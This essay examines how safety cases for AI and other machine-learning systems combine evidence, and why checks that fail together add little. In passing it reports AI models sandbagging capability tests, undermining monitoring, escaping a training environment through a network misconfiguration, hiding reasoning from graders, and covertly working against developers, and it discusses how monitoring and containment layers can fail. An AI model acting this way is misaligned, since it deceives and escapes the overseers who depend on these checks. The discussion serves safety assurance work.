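Explanations can help developers decide where to test, and tests can show that the usual kinds of failure are rare, but neither is usually enough to show that a system is safe for a dangerous job. Developers therefore hope that several incomplete pieces of evidence will be convincing together. That depends largely on whether one method catches the faults that another misses, and there is very little data on this.

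### Why the results don't add up

The makers of the X-ray program might have heat maps, a miss rate and a hazard analysis, which differ in almost every respect:

| Evidence | Form | What it describes | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A picture | One output for one film | The map doesn't match what the model computes |
| Miss rate | A proportion | The model on a group of patients | The hospital has different patients or scanners |
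| Hazard analysis | A list of ways patients could come to harm | The whole hospital process | Staff work differently, or the analysts overlooked something |

If the makers gave each kind of evidence a mark out of ten and took the average, excellent heat maps could offset a bad miss rate in the score without helping the patients whose pneumonia the program missed.

It makes more sense to connect the pieces in a chain. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) does this for AI systems trained through debate, a game in which human judgements help decide who wins. The developer has to defend four claims:

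1. Training has nearly reached an equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use won't push the error rate above ε.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable outcomes with an error rate of ε.

The first three claims establish an error rate, and the fourth needs a hazard analysis for a system with that rate. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be fine for a system that only answers questions, but not for one that could delete a company's backups with a single mistake. The case fails if any of the four claims is false.

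### From a gap in the data to an accident

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes a more general chain for learned components. It starts from the fault, error and failure of the taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, and adapts them to models whose weaknesses come from training. Burton's example is a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car, where an accident might develop like this:

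1. The training images include very few people in wheelchairs.
2. The model therefore doesn't learn to recognise them reliably.
3. Someone in a wheelchair crosses the road at dusk, and the model misses them.
4. The car's other checks don't correct the mistake, so the car doesn't brake.

Burton sorts the evidence into four categories, which bear on different points in the chain:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
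|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | How often the whole system breaks a safety requirement | Tests of how often the car detects a pedestrian too late |
| Weaknesses in the model | The distribution of errors, the model's robustness and the conditions that trigger mistakes | Tests with wheelchair users in different light |
| Measures during operation | The share of the model's dangerous errors that other checks catch | A comparison with radar |
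| Measures during design | Changes to the data, the model or its task | More training images of wheelchair users |

Explanations belong mostly to the second category. Burton warns that they may not measure anything that leads to failures, but thinks they can support other analyses, for example when engineers use heat maps to work out why the model failed on certain images.

No single category is usually enough, in Burton's view, so the safety argument has to draw on all of them. In slightly simplified form, the inference is:

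(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

For each kind of weakness, E is a test result and VT is its target. OT is the share of the resulting errors that other checks catch during operation, and DC is the share they need to catch. λ is the whole system's failure rate, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets its safety requirements.

The arrow stands for a judgement that the evidence is good enough, not a proof. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants engineers to make it as small as possible, but doesn't provide a way to measure it. The pedestrian example also contains no test results. The model is a useful way to organise evidence, but it hasn't been shown to produce correct conclusions.

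Burton's OT is the right figure to use in the formula because it counts only the errors that the model makes. Suppose the camera model misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar detects 90% of all pedestrians. If the radar also detects 90% of those the camera misses, the car misses only 1 in 10,000. But the camera may mostly miss people who are partly hidden behind parked vans, and the radar may struggle with them too. If the radar detects only 60% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the car misses 4 in 10,000.

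### Putting a number on confidence

Some engineers would like to calculate how confident they should be in a whole assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby give two simple rules for this. If a claim follows from several smaller, independent claims, engineers can multiply their confidence in each. They can also add up their doubts about each, which gives a more cautious answer.

With 20 claims at 99% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 82%, and adding up the doubts leaves 80%. At 95% each, multiplying gives 36%, and the doubts add up to 100%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence. A long case made of fairly convincing claims can therefore justify very little confidence in its conclusion. Adding the doubts is safe even if the claims depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend it where the smaller claims only suggest the larger one, but then engineers should also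 include their doubt about that step.

Other methods are more elaborate. A *Bayesian network* specifies how the probability of each claim depends on the others. *Dempster–Shafer theory* lets engineers leave some of their belief undecided instead of dividing all of it between "true" and "false". According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence, including five based on Bayesian networks and five based on Dempster–Shafer theory. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

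Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to check the logic of a case before assessing confidence in it. Here too they mostly prefer words to numbers. Under one possible rule, a claim that rests on 15 to 25 claims of "high" confidence would get "medium" confidence. They would use a Bayesian network only for a single step with dependent evidence, and think experts can seldom supply all the probabilities it needs. But they recommend trying a range of numbers to see what difference each makes. This is a sensible compromise, because numbers that nobody can justify shouldn't decide whether a system goes into use, but they can show which assumption matters most.

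### When a second check adds nothing

The rules above apply when an argument needs all of its claims to be true. An engineer may instead have two separate lines of evidence, often called the *legs* of an argument, for the same claim. A second leg is supposed to reduce doubt, whereas each extra claim in a chain adds to it.

To see how much a second kind of evidence can add, suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious fault (all the numbers here are invented). Tests pass 30% of the faulty models and 95% of the sound ones, so 60 faulty and 760 sound models pass. A model that passes therefore has a 7.3% chance of being faulty (60 out of 820), down from 20% before testing.

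The developers then examine explanations of the models that passed. This check finds no problem in 50% of faulty models and 90% of sound ones. If the two checks err independently, 30 faulty and 684 sound models pass both, and the probability of a fault falls to 4.2% (30 out of 714).

But the faulty models that pass the tests may be the ones whose explanations look clean. If 54 of those 60 look clean, the probability is 54 out of 738, which is still 7.3%. The second check has added nothing. In terms of odds, which are the number of faulty models for each sound one, the calculation is:

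odds after both checks = odds after the tests × P(clean | fault, tests passed) / P(clean | no fault, tests passed)

The fraction is 0.5/0.9 if the checks are independent, and 0.9/0.9 in the second case. Here are the results for four possible levels of overlap:

| Faulty models that pass the tests and also look clean | Probability of a fault after both checks |
|---|---|
| 6 of 60 | 0.9% |
| 30 of 60 | 4.2% |
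| 54 of 60 | 7.3% |
| 60 of 60 | 8.1% |

The explanation check could be equally accurate in all four rows. In the third row, for example, it could miss 54 of the faulty models that passed the tests and 46 of the 140 that failed them, which is still half of all 200. Researchers who evaluated the check by itself would report a 50% miss rate for every row, so a developer couldn't tell from that figure which row applied.

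In the last row, a clean result makes a fault slightly more likely, because the check flags some sound models but never flags a faulty one that passed the tests. Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed two-legged safety arguments and also found that a second leg can increase confidence in a claim, but that favourable evidence from it sometimes reduces confidence.

#### Shared blind spots

Two checks often miss the same fault because they use the same data. If the X-ray program reacts to a tag that only one hospital puts on its films, and none of the available films come from that hospital, the program will pass its tests and its heat maps won't show the fault either. Testing it on that hospital's films would probably reveal more than making heat maps for another thousand of the old films.

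The checks may also share a list of hazards, a team or an AI assistant. Lee and colleagues sort evidence for AI safety cases into seven families, including test results and expert judgement, and expect the families to overlap in real cases. Evidence from two different families may therefore not be independent.

With language models, the shared weakness may be an ability of the model itself. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it can deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities and undermine monitoring. A poor test score and a lack of monitoring alerts could then both result from the model's interference.

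Repeating the same check usually adds the least independent evidence. GPT-6 Astra's three misses in Liu and Yang's audits all concerned the same stroke model. If the misses had fallen at random, this would happen about once in 2,500 times. A hospital that took that model's three clean audits as three independent reasons for confidence would have been badly wrong about it.

### Minimum standards and trade-offs

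The properties may conflict even when there is good evidence about each one. For example, a readable model may be less accurate than a black box. A developer can set a separate minimum for each property or let an improvement in one make up for a loss in another.

Burton treats this as an optimisation problem. If the car has good ways to filter out false alarms but none to recover missed pedestrians, the engineers should accept more false alarms from the model in return for fewer misses. The formula still has a target for every property, but the right value for each depends on the others.

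Setting the targets separately can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a regulator allows the camera to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and requires the radar to catch at least 90% of those misses. A car that just meets both standards misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. A second car's camera misses 1 in 800, but its radar catches 95% of those misses, so the car misses only 1 in 16,000. The second car fails the camera standard even though it is safer.

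The regulator could avoid this by setting a limit on the remaining risk and letting companies choose how to meet it. A hospital could then choose a readable model over a more accurate one, as long as the harm from mistakes its doctors didn't catch stayed within the limit.

Some requirements should still have their own minimum. For example, a lender has a duty to explain a refusal, however low its error rate. Separate minimums also make sense when nobody can calculate the remaining risk, as with frontier language models, because any rule for trading one property against another would be a guess.

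A minimum standard is useful only if someone can measure whether a company has met it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

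OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. Perplexity would therefore need a lot more work before a regulator could enforce a limit based on it.

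### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

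*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes three layers that the documentation should cover: alignment training to make the model less likely to misbehave, containment to limit what it can reach, and monitoring to catch misbehaviour that still occurs. The proposal is narrower than a case for releasing a model because, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, it doesn't cover use inside or outside the company.

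People combine the evidence through a review. After the training team writes its case, another team member looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause all the affected runs at once.

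The veto is better than an average score in one respect, because strong evidence about one layer can't offset serious doubts about another. But the reviewers work for the same company and may rely on the same documents, so several approvals aren't necessarily much stronger evidence than one.

The value of having three layers also depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer misses 1 in 100 cases of misbehaviour and the failures are independent, all three miss 1 in a million. If the monitor instead misses half of what gets past the first two, the figure is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high. A model that can escape its test environment might well be good at hiding what it is doing, so the second figure may be closer to reality.

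One of the guidelines addresses this kind of dependence. The automated graders that score the model's work during training shouldn't see its written reasoning. If they saw it, the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Alignment training would then appear to succeed, and the monitor would lose a valuable source of evidence.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that multiple layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". The company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls once the model has wider access. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. This plan is reasonable, but that judgement requires knowing roughly how often the layers fail together.

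IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model OpenAI was training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since described a "Control Room" that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so a mistake in one research project's software shouldn't disable it. Separating safeguards in this way is better evidence that they are independent than having more of them.

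Another option is to organise the case around possible harms instead of layers. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes Anthropic's six-month analysis of Claude Opus 4, which produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The usual division of a case into the model's capabilities, its alignment and the controls around it proved inadequate for current models. With pathways, reviewers can ask which safeguards would stop each one and whether a single weakness would defeat all those safeguards. Pathways are also closer than layers to Burton's chain from a cause to an accident.

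### Counting the faults that both checks miss

To find out what a second check adds, researchers need to apply both checks to the same models and record both results for each model, along with whether it really has a fault. Separate accuracy figures for the two checks aren't enough. The most important number is the share of faulty models passing the first check that also pass the second.

For the invented example, about ten faulty models that passed the tests would usually be enough to distinguish 50% from 90%. Since the tests pass 30% of faulty models, the researchers would need to start with about 33. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points would take about 100 faulty models that passed, so the researchers would need to start with more than 300. Better tests make it harder to learn whether the second check adds anything, because fewer faulty models pass. If only 1% passed,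 the same estimate would require starting with about 10,000 faulty models.

The faults also need to be of many kinds. AuditBench had 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours, so results for models with the same behaviour may be closely related. Researchers should include some faults that were discovered only in use, because two methods may overlap to a different degree on planted faults than on natural ones.

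If explanation checks caught about half of the faults that good tests miss, across many kinds of fault, developers could reasonably count them as a second line of evidence. If they caught only about 10%, and raised false alarms about as often, passing them should not increase anyone's confidence. The answer may well differ between medical models and language models, and between explanation methods.

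Some relevant data could come from the outside assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* discusses. Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

1. Training didn't encourage it.
2. Strong tests don't provoke it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

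The third of these four lines of evidence depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence if the reasoning is hard to detect.

METR's assessment is closer to what is needed, because it will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run. But it covers only one run, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed say that the terms of the assessments make it easy for the company to hide information. METR could still make a useful start by reporting, for each failure it finds, which of OpenAI's checks should have caught it and which did.
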